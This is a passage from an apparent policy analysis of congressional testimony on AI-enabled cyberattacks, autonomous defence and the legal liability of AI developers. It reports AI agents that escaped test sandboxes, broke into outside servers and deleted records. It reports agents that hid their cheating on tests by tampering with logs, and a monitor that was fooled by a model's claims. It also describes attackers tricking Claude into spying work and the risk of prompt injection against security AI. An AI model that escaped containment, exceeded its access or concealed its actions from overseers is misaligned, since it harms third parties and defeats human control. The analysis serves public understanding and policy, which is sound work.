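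One objection is that public money would pay for the failures of bad products, which would give the companies that sell them less reason to improve and utilities less reason to choose suppliers carefully. Segal said people have known for a long time that software is shoddy. This is a reason to put pressure on software makers as well, but not much of a reason to leave a hospital exposed in the meantime, since the hospital cannot rewrite the software it bought ten years ago.

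Nancy Mace's suggestion that private organisations may need to lead on safeguards has the same problem. It suits a bank with a large security department, but the operators that Leiserson's institute worries about have no staff who could take on that role.

### Would it have helped in November?

Neither request would have done much about the November outages.

CIRCIA's reporting rules concern cyber incidents, and probably don't cover an outage that a company causes by installing a faulty patch, with no intruder involved. Congress could write a wider rule that also covered serious outages. It would not prevent the first failure, but it might prevent later ones. If one bank told CISA within hours that a particular patch had brought down its payment system, other banks could hold off installing it. That helps only when many organisations are installing the same patch. Clayton described the outages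 as unrelated, which suggests that no single patch caused them all. If so, a warning from one victim would have been of little use to the next.

Reporting would help more with the hacks that Segal described. An agency that sees several intrusions together may recognize them as one campaign, even if each looks minor to its victim. Leiserson made this point with his remark about the straw.

As for the government standing in, the organisations on the November list already had money and expertise, and these did not prevent that week's problems. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase can afford excellent engineers, and the NSA and the FAA are part of the government that would provide the help.

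That does not undermine Leiserson's recommendation, because organisations without resources face a different danger. A utility with nobody to install patches will not have an outage caused by hurried patching. It stays online with its vulnerabilities unpatched, and the harm comes later, when somebody exploits them. This may partly explain why no small operators appear on the list, although reporters are also much more likely to notice a failure at JPMorgan Chase than one at a county water board.

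Himes accepted that the "breakneck pace" of patching might cause more frequent outages but called it vital to the security of all IT infrastructure. Lindsay similarly argued that a flight delay of a few hours may be worth accepting to avoid a much more damaging hack. Large organisations are now accepting such disruption, but small ones often cannot, so they still face the larger risk of being hacked.

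The cheapest help the government can offer is a warning, and CISA has for years offered free scans for known flaws in internet-connected systems. But AI is making warnings plentiful, and a utility with one part-time technician needs someone to fix the flaws rather than a longer list of them.

Testing patches for many operators at once would be more useful. Thousands of small utilities and hospitals run similar equipment. A public team could try each urgent patch on that equipment, find out what it breaks, and publish instructions. This would restore the testing that organisations skip when they are in a hurry. It would also cost far less than having every utility test patches separately, which most would not do at all.

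Central help carries the risk that one mistake can affect every hospital at once. If a government team pushed the same faulty patch to every rural hospital on the same night, it would cause a worse outage than anything in November. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused this kind of simultaneous failure among the company's customers in 2024. Any such programme would have to install patches in stages and keep a tested way of undoing them, however urgent the flaw.

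Finding someone to do the work is the harder problem. CISA is the natural choice, but Walkinshaw noted that the administration had cut its staff and budget dramatically while attacks were rising. Mullin told the committee that the agency could still meet its mission "because of new technology that has come in", but Starks notes that he did not say what technology he meant. Members of both parties pressed Mullin to hire faster, but he had no news about the pace of hiring. In mid-November the agency still had an acting director while the Senate considered a nominee.

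New technology could well let a smaller staff scan more systems and sort more reports. It is less likely to replace the person who drives to a water plant, finds out what an old controller is connected to, and decides whether it is safe to restart. If Congress wants the government to protect organisations that cannot defend themselves, it will have to pay for the staff. Both parties have pressed Mullin, which suggests that this may be one of the easier things to agree on.

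The remedy Andersen urged on 17 November fits the outages best. He wanted engineers to build systems that can withstand and recover from disruption, whether from an IT outage, a bad patch, a modernisation project gone wrong or an attack. He worried that excitement about AI-discovered flaws had made people forget this. In practice, it means keeping a second system that doesn't receive a patch until the first has run safely with it for a while, rehearsing how to undo a change, and having a way to keep working without the computer.

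If a faulty update caused the ground stop or the NSA's network failure, a backup running the older version could have shortened it. Microsoft's customers could not have repaired Outlook, but those with another way to reach their staff would have lost less of the day.

Organisations with very little money can also take some of these measures. Andersen's example was keeping clean drinking water flowing into people's houses. A water plant whose operators can still run the pumps by hand, and have practised doing so, can get through a faulty software patch or a cyber intrusion without first finding out which it is.

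## Sam Rubin's testimony: attacks that use AI and defence that uses AI

Sam Rubin's testimony was about finding intruders in a network and removing them, which a water plant still has to do even if it can run its pumps by hand. According to White, Rubin told members that awareness of AI-based defence is growing but that too few organisations have adopted it. There is "just too much data, and it's moving too fast for humans alone", he said. He wanted security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intruders, to use AI for "autonomous detection and response", meaning software that finds and stops an attack without waiting for a person.

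There is now good evidence that some attacks move as fast as Rubin says. There is much less evidence on how well the defensive software works, and a lot of that evidence comes from companies that sell the software.

### How fast attacks have become

Unit 42's best evidence on speed is a single case. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that took less than ten hours. It estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks to do as much damage.

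The attacker got in through a public API endpoint, an address where outside programs can exchange data with a company's systems, and sent an AI agent to map the internal network. Agents then searched the company's source code, took top-level credentials and the master keys to its cloud AI services, and triggered unauthorised runs of its software build system. Several agents attacked different layers of the defences in parallel, sharing information through text files. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, with dozens of findings that the agents had exploited.

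The human chose to attack, directed the agents and negotiated the ransom. During the negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 about using frontier models and agent software built for attacks. The attacker had some reason to exaggerate, because a frightened victim may pay sooner. But the investigators also found traces of simultaneous calls to several AI models, the agents' shared notes, and scripts they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The claim that AI was involved therefore seems well supported, but the two-week comparison is an expert guess.

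The attack needed no zero-day and relied mostly on known methods, but its speed was new. The agents used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Unit 42's broader figures are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *AI-Driven Incidents Add Pressure as Companies Prepare for Post-Quantum Security* (2026) reports that the unit's caseload has quadrupled and that investigations are taking longer. The caseload figure comes without a starting date or counting method, so the increase could reflect more attacks, more customers, or more companies calling for help after a summer of alarming news.

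The unit also publishes an incident response report based on its casework. Palo Alto Networks (2025) told Congress that, according to this report, attackers exploited three or more "attack surfaces" in 70% of incidents, which forced defenders to watch laptops, networks, cloud services and staff at once. The cases come from organisations that called in Unit 42, usually because something had already gone wrong, so they are a good guide to what a serious attack looks like but not to how common such attacks are.

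### Two attacks that other companies found

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into only a few of them. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* calls the targets American, but Anthropic's announcement described them as global.

Logan Graham of Anthropic told a House hearing the following month that the group had automated 80% to 90% of the operation, according to MeriTalk. Claude scouted the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People picked the targets and stepped in at critical decision points. They deceived Claude by telling it that the work was legitimate security testing and by splitting it into pieces that looked harmless. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting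 credentials that did not work.

Graham said AI-enabled attacks still required human guidance, but he expected them to need less of it over time. The ransom case that Unit 42 published nine months later suggests he was right.

Anthropic caught the spies by noticing suspicious activity on its own service, then banned their accounts and warned the victims. This kind of detection works only when attackers use a model that runs on the developer's servers. If they download an open-weight model and run it themselves, no developer can notice the activity.

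In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google's Sandra Joyce said the criminals in the case Google reported that year had used an AI model to support both finding and weaponizing a zero-day flaw. They planned to exploit it on a mass scale. Because Joyce said only that the model supported this work, humans may still have done much of it, and the criminals made the plan themselves.

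Google's threat intelligence group discovered the campaign and worked with the software's maker to patch the flaw before mass exploitation could begin. Joyce also warned that attackers do not need the best models, because they can get useful results from weaker ones by adding a harness, which is software built around a model to put it to use. Rules for frontier models alone would therefore not cover some of the danger.

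Both cases support Rubin's description of the threat but only weakly support his remedy. An AI developer caught the spies and a threat intelligence team caught the criminals, and neither detection was credited to autonomous software on a victim's network.

### The cases from late 2026

In October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described a criminal who got around AI safety controls and used AI for several kinds of crime at once, including stealing credentials, planning internet telephone fraud and taking data from databases. A criminal would once have needed different skills or partners for each.

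A month later Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, described campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins across several platforms. The agents relied on standard tools, whose use is hard to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work. But they also left distinct traces of how they operated, which detection software can look for.

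Attackers are working on that problem too. In the June case that GAO describes, criminals used agents to test malicious code against security products. The agents also searched security research for new techniques and reported which ones worked. A product that blocked earlier attacks may do worse against code that attackers have already tested against it.

### Inside a security operations centre

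Every computer on a network keeps logs, records of events such as who signed in, which program started and where data went. A large organisation can produce millions of entries a day. Detection software checks them against fixed rules, such as one that flags twenty failed passwords followed by a successful one, or against a statistical model of normal behaviour. If an accountant's laptop connects to an engineering database at 3 am for the first time, the software raises an alert.

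An analyst then triages the alert, which means looking at it and the related log entries and deciding whether to dismiss it, investigate further or treat it as an attack. Most alerts are harmless. For example, the accountant may be working late on a project with the engineers.

If the attack is real, the analyst contains it by cutting the computer off from the network, disabling the account or cancelling the stolen credentials. Investigators can then work out how the intruder got in, remove anything left behind and restore the damaged systems.

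GAO notes that defenders have used various kinds of AI for decades, and that generative AI now lets them search large amounts of network information quickly. Many organisations already have some AI in their security products, so "adoption" is ambiguous. Rubin's complaint makes most sense if he meant newer tools that can investigate and act.

### More alerts than anyone can read

Suppose four analysts each work an eight-hour shift and spend ten minutes on each alert. Together they can read 192 alerts a day. Suppose also that an intrusion sets off three alerts that look just like the harmless ones, so the analysts are in effect choosing at random which alerts to read. They miss the intrusion if they read none of the three.

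| Alerts per day | Share the analysts can read | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | Under 0.1% |
| 500 | 38% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 74% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 86% |

The analysts work equally hard in every row. Real teams do better than chance because their software ranks alerts by severity, but an intruder with a valid password and ordinary tools may set off only low-severity alerts.

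AI can help a lot here without the power to block anything. Software can read all 1,000 alerts and pass on only the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts, the analysts get about ten false alarms a day, plus the real attacks it detects. They can check those ten in well under an hour if they share the work. This solves most of the volume problem, as long as the software rarely dismisses a real attack.

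The case for autonomous containment therefore rests mainly on time. Analysts who work from nine to five leave the network unwatched for sixteen hours, and the ten-hour ransom attack could start and finish in one night. When the same attack took two weeks, the day shift had ten working days to notice it. An organisation can hire a night shift, but keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five employees.

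Reading an alert is also no use if nobody acts on it. In 2013, the retailer Target's detection software raised alarms about thieves' malicious code before they stole some 40 million payment card numbers. According to press reports the following year, the company had switched off a feature that could have deleted the code automatically.

### What happens when software may act

Software with permission to contain an attack can isolate a computer within seconds, at any hour. But the ten false alarms a day in the example then become about 300 wrongly isolated computers or locked accounts a month. If a real intrusion happens once a month, the software interrupts about 300 innocent activities for every attack it stops, and cutting the error rate to a tenth still leaves 30. The ratio is poor even for fairly accurate software because real attacks are so rare.

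Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the software blocks. If an employee loses the use of a laptop for half an hour each time, 300 interruptions a month add up to 150 lost hours of work. Many companies would accept that to avoid a ransom attack, though they would want to reduce the number. Wrongly isolating a hospital's patient records would be more serious, because the defender would have caused an outage, much as a badly tested patch can. An attacker who learned what triggers the software could also set it off deliberately to disrupt the victim's systems.

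It makes sense to let software take small, reversible actions on its own and to require a person's approval for large ones. GAO's policy options include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI system initiates. A stricter option would restrict the use of autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until it is certified. GAO also suggests keeping a fallback, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case the AI fails.

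Requiring a person to authorise the response loses some of the software's speed, since that person may be asleep. How much this matters depends on when the software detects the attack. In the ransom case, cutting one suspicious connection near the start would probably have disrupted very little. Cancelling top-level credentials several hours later could have stopped much of the company's own work, and a person ought to make that decision. Early detection therefore makes it easier to let software act without approval, because the action needed is smaller.

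Defensive AI can also become a target. GAO warns that generative AI brings new risks that expand the attack surface. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, an intruder might use a file name to tell the model that the activity is an authorised test. One of Anthropic's monitors made a related mistake when it accepted a model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated.

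In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Google's Royal Hansen said organisations could adapt older protections, such as cleaning and limiting a system's inputs. Those measures help, but a security model has to read material that attackers wrote, which is a good reason to limit the actions it can take based on what it reads.

Organisations also need to be able to find out later what the software did. 40% struggle to do this with AI agents, according to a Palo Alto Networks report on cloud security (cited in Pogorelec, 2026). The figure is for AI agents generally, but it is quite relevant to an agent that can lock people out of their accounts. A company that cannot work out why its software disabled the payroll system will have trouble preventing a repeat, and may also mistake its own agent's activity for an intruder's, or the reverse.

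### Small organisations

A rural hospital with no security staff on duty at night has the most to gain from software that acts alone, but it is also badly placed to use it. GAO lists cost, a shortage of AI skills and difficulties with integration among the obstacles, and a small organisation is likely to face all of them. Somebody has to connect the product to old equipment, train it to recognise normal activity and undo its mistakes. Without that person, the hospital could have to choose between tolerating frequent false alarms and switching the product off.

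A small organisation can pay an outside company to watch its network instead. But help is scarce once an attack is under way. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a November weekend when victims of AI-enabled attacks kept phoning Greg Davison. He contacted incident response firms, but they had no spare capacity. EconoTimes reports that the venture capital firm Costanoa Ventures could not find a response team after a breach either. A county water board probably can't count on finding one.

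The shortage strengthens Rubin's argument, because an organisation may never need a team of investigators if software contains an attack in its first few minutes. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that Palo Alto Networks researchers warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. Hiring more analysts would be slow, and the organisations with the least money would get them last.

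For those organisations, though, autonomous defence is probably not the first thing to buy. The low-skill attacker in GAO's February case got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Multi-factor authentication is cheap to turn on and doesn't isolate anyone's computer by mistake. It would not have stopped everything the agents did in the ransom case, but it blocks some of the easiest attacks.

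### How well the products work

Rubin previously made the case for AI in defence to Congress in November 2023, when he testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. In *Palo Alto Networks Advises U.S. Government on AI and Cybersecurity*, written after that testimony, Rubin (2023) said that his company used AI to detect 1.5 million new attacks a day, and that it blocked 8.6 billion attacks a day in total.

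These numbers show that the company's products operate on a scale no human team could match. They do not measure how many attacks the products missed or how much legitimate activity they blocked, which would also raise the count. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so buyers cannot easily compare the products for themselves.

The best example from outside the industry's marketing is the Hugging Face break-in, where AI helped the company notice the intruding agents and analyse what they had done. This supports using AI to sort alerts and investigate. It is weaker evidence for autonomous containment, because the agents still got deep into the company's systems. Better security products alone will also not stop commercial models' safety filters from blocking defenders along with attackers.

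Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this subject. Its web page about the ten-hour ransom attack lists a product called Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense above the account of the attack. Unit 42 warned in August that attackers now have the advantage and that organisations are unprepared for what comes next (Kapko, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, 2026). The company's chief executive had predicted in late 2025 that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) called the prediction partly a sales pitch, but also a remarkable reality check from a company that sells the solutions.

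That seems fair. A company can profit from a true warning, and people with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions about defensive AI. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged federal agencies to use defensive AI more. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer, who wanted much stricter rules for AI developers, also recommended giving government agencies wider access to AI security tools.

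The seller's interest matters more in deciding which product to buy and how much it should be allowed to do without human approval. Before an agency lets software contain attacks on its own, it could run the software for a few months in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Testers could stage attacks during the trial. The agency would then know how many attacks the software missed, how many legitimate activities it would have interrupted, and how much sooner it would have acted than the staff did. GAO's options include validating such tools before and during deployment and expanding the environments for testing them. If agencies published the results, a hospital that cannot afford its own trial could use them too.

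## Neil Chilson's testimony: applying existing law

Faster detection limits the damage from a break-in, but someone still has to pay for that damage. Neil Chilson told the members that existing law can hold a large American company responsible if the intruder is a model it was testing. He is a lawyer and computer scientist who has worked at the FTC, according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography in the records of an earlier House hearing.

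### From human decisions to legal responsibility

In Johnson's report of the testimony, the argument has three steps:

1. People made the decisions that led to the break-ins. They built the sandboxes, gave the agents credentials and objectives, and started and watched over the runs.
2. The law can require people to make such choices "with reasonable care" and hold them responsible when they don't.
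3. Congress should therefore "put our existing laws to work", by overseeing the agencies and getting the FTC in particular to act more aggressively.

The claim about human decisions fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI's staff removed the filters, saw agents get past the controls, and resumed the tests anyway. The claim also fits the tests that Irregular ran, where somebody left a connection open. It is harder to apply to the Medicare case, because looking up public spending on medicines is an ordinary task. If anybody was careless, it was probably much earlier, when OpenAI trained the model or decided how freely it could use the internet.

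The weak point in the argument is the word "can", because a legislature can require reasonable care of almost anybody. It is a separate question whether current law already requires it of AI developers, with penalties large enough to matter. Eric Burlison asked more or less that question when he asked where existing laws are inadequate.

Burlison mentioned the laws against fraud and theft, but those generally require a dishonest purpose, and nobody has found one among the developers' staff. The CFAA, Section 5 and ordinary negligence law are more likely to apply.

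### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA covers nearly every computer on the internet, because its definition of a "protected computer" includes any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Access is without authorisation when the intruder has no permission to enter. The law also covers people who are allowed to use a computer but enter parts of it that are closed to them.

For most offences, prosecutors must also prove a harmful result and a particular state of mind:

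- For obtaining information, the accused must have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.
- For computer fraud, the accused must have acted knowingly and with intent to defraud.
- For damage by code or commands, the accused must have knowingly sent them and intended the damage.
- For reckless damage, the accused must have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation and then caused the damage recklessly. A lesser offence needs no recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

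A separate provision protects non-public federal computers, where intentional unauthorised access is a crime even if the intruder takes nothing.

### One break-in, element by element

Suppose a developer turns off the filters that block a model from hacking and tests it in a sandbox. The model finds a way onto the internet, gets into an outside company's server with a stolen password, copies some user records and deletes others. Nobody at the developer asked it to leave the sandbox or attack the company.

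| What prosecutors must prove | The example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A protected computer | The server is on the internet | None |
| No authorisation | The server's owner never gave permission | Very little |
| A result | The model copied records and deleted others | Very little |
| Access by the accused | The model did it, using the developer's machines | Moderate |
| Intentional access | Nobody at the developer wanted the break-in | Severe |

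The model is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it and would have to treat it as the developer's tool. A useful precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction, although the program had spread without further direction from him.

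Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, cite the Morris case in *AI Gone Rogue* to support prosecuting developers. They think a company that disables a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it any route to the internet could be liable for recklessness.

This stretches the text, because the provision they quote requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there. Similarly, in their other main precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car with a remote software update, but it had sent that update on purpose. The developer in the example never meant to enter anybody's server.

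*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face incident. He said the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. The substitution matters legally because a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, since the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. Current law has no comparable way to attribute an AI agent's intent to anyone, however purposefully the agent behaves.

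### Could the staff's knowledge be enough?

Prosecutors might look for intent among the developer's staff instead. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, considers three situations:

- If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is simply the user's tool, and the case is straightforward.
- If a user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, much depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable.
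- If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

The firm adds that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could make the unanticipated case easier to prosecute. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face incident included both. The firm also points to wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided confirming.

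Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at Rimon Law, similarly told Johnson that only the first organisation to have such an incident could say it did not know its model might do this, and that after several incidents a further break-in is at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument applies better to future cases than to most of those now public. The Google break-ins and Anthropic's first three cases all began before any developer had announced such an incident. OpenAI is the exception, because some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. Even there, the evidence points towards recklessness rather than intent, because knowing that an agent might get out and attack somebody is different from intending it to enter Hugging Face's servers.

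Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute. He is probably right, at least on the facts OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone expected a particular break-in and let it proceed.

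As Cohen and colleagues explain, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may bring more prosecutions of criminals who use AI agents, but it does not solve the problem because an executive order cannot remove an element of a crime.

Johnson's two accounts of the intent requirement are right about the main difficulty but imprecise on details. In his report on the hearing, he describes a need for "specific intent" to access a computer without authorisation. Lawyers usually reserve that phrase for a further purpose, such as intent to defraud. The offence of obtaining information requires no such purpose, so someone who deliberately breaks in out of curiosity can be guilty.

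The October article also says the law "specifies" that prosecutors must be ready to prove the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That wording comes from the Justice Department's manual for its own prosecutors, which the department can change without Congress. But relaxing the manual's requirement would make little difference to the example, because the statute itself requires intentional access.

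### Suing under the CFAA

Victims of a CFAA violation can sue for compensation or a court order. They must show one of several kinds of harm, most often losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face's repair costs would probably meet that threshold easily.

A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, but the victim still has to show that the defendant violated the Act, so the problem of intent remains. The same subsection excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. AI developers would rely on that exclusion, since many critics accuse them of bad design.

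The most relevant civil case so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to Alston & Bird, Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts to shop for them. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had expressly withdrawn its permission. The court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

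The ruling suggests that judges will apply the CFAA to AI agents without waiting for a new law. It does less to help a victim of an agentic hack, because the court did not have to decide whether anyone intended the access. Perplexity built Comet to enter those accounts and, according to Amazon, kept doing so after Amazon objected.

### Section 5: deception and unfairness

White reports that Chilson wanted the FTC to continue overseeing AI developers' security practices under Section 5. The FTC does not have to prove under Section 5 that a company intended any harm, which is an important advantage over the CFAA in cases of agentic hacking.

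Under the FTC's test, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A break-in by itself does not mislead anyone. Anthropic falsely told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but this does not meet the test because Claude is not a consumer.

Deception law becomes more useful when developers make public promises. In August OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its tests. If it broke that promise while still advertising it, the FTC could argue that customers had chosen its products partly because of a false claim. The same reasoning could give some force to the voluntary safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September.

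Unfairness is the more natural charge for the break-in itself. The FTC must show that a practice:

- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- causes injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid; and
- does not bring benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

In the example, consumers could not have avoided the injury, since the people whose records the model copied had probably never heard of the test. The developer would argue, correctly, that hacking tests make AI safer, but the FTC could answer that a properly sealed test would have provided nearly all the same benefits. That answer would be especially strong if the developer, like OpenAI, had resumed testing after finding that its agents could get out.

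Consumer injury is often the hardest part of the FTC's case to prove. The case would be fairly good where Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It would be poor for the New South Wales fire statistics, which are not personal information. The Hugging Face incident falls between the two because the main known harm was to the company. The FTC can also rely on likely injury, so it need not wait for someone to misuse the data, but it must show more than an embarrassing security lapse.

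### What the FTC has done so far

The FTC has brought data security cases since the early 2000s. One of the most important was against the hotel company Wyndham, after intruders broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment card details of more than 600,000 people. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat inadequate security as an unfair practice. The court also thought Wyndham had fair warning that it could be liable, certainly after the second attack. The FTC could make much the same argument about OpenAI's warnings in May and June.

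The Wyndham case differs because the company failed to keep intruders out of its systems, whereas an AI developer fails to contain its own model. However, the FTC has won a case against a company whose carelessly designed product harmed other people. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to take other people's money. A federal appeals court held Neovi responsible in 2010, although the victims were not its customers and it had not intended to rob them.

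Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has taken a narrower view of the agency's power over AI companies. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls Ferguson's dissent two years ago from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the agency should not punish a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool.

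That objection is weaker when an AI agent hacks a system during a test, because no outsider misused the model and the developer or its contractor was running it. Zweifel-Keegan thinks that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not.

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the investigation began in the summer and that the agency planned to request information from the companies and from METR. It also cites an ABC report that the investigation concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts. Neither broadcaster described the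 specific conduct under investigation, so the break-ins may be only part of it.

By the time of the hearing, the FTC had not publicly brought a case over an agentic hack, which makes Chilson's recommendation hard to judge. The agency may be building a careful case, or it may have found the law harder to apply than he expects.

Even a successful case might cost a developer little at first, because the FTC can usually seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule. For a first offence under Section 5, it more often gets an order requiring better practices and outside audits, sometimes for twenty years. Such an order could still be valuable because it would make promises about sealed sandboxes and monitoring legally binding.

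Such an order has to be precise. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a reasonable security programme without forbidding any particular practice. An order telling OpenAI to "test models responsibly" might fail for the same reason. An order requiring OpenAI to cut off internet access by default and stop a test after an escape would be much easier to enforce.

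Enforcement can also be slow. Seven years passed between the first Wyndham intrusion and the appeals court's ruling. Burlison worried that technology will have changed by the time a regulation takes effect, and that concern applies at least as strongly to enforcement that takes this long.

### Negligence claims by victims

Negligence is the existing law closest to Chilson's idea of reasonable care, and it does not require proof of intent. A victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it harm that the law compensates. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed would give Hugging Face good evidence of carelessness.

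The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Many states restrict negligence claims for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Spending on staff time and replacement credentials may fall under that restriction, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

Alston & Bird note that a recent California law generally prevents defendants, including developers, from avoiding liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. A victim must still prove its case.

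Applying existing law also requires somebody to sue. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack...*. He heads the best-known victim, so his view is notable support for Chilson. But if Hugging Face settles its differences with OpenAI privately, the courts will get no chance to test whether those laws are sufficient.

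A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI in a California court over the incident. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

The group is relying on California's computer-access law, which covers people who knowingly cause unauthorised access as well as those who carry it out themselves. It is broader than the CFAA in this respect, which could be important. The group would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and it may have trouble showing that it can sue over a break-in at somebody else's company.

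In October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law could help victims who have no contract with the company whose model attacked them.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Senators had discussed many of these problems two months before Chilson testified. Sam Altman had been invited at short notice. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it received the invitation the previous Friday and that it had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress.

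Ohm partly endorsed existing law. He said that Section 5 and state tort law, which covers negligence and similar claims, could make companies accountable, and he praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations. Chilson would have agreed with most of this. But Ohm also expected "a lot of confusing case law" and told Liu he would prefer a clearer statute. He was more doubtful about criminal law, because it requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

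Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests, including by interfering with logs. Concealment by a human is evidence of a guilty mind, but when agents hide their actions from the developer's staff, it becomes even harder to prove that any person knew what was happening.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The CFAA is much easier to apply to attacks like this because a human intended the intrusion, although prosecutors still have to find that person.

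Views did not split along the usual party lines. Josh Hawley focused on liability, while his fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of their concern that American limits could help China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which censors the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

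Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The White House had announced one the day before, and President Trump had called it "morally binding". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley rejected AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. In his view, the companies were admitting that their product was out of control while refusing responsibility for it.

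### Hawley's proposal

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to change the CFAA itself. Reports differ on whether they had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act by the start of October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had, whereas LaCasse describes it as a plan.

The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage or recklessly letting it cause loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

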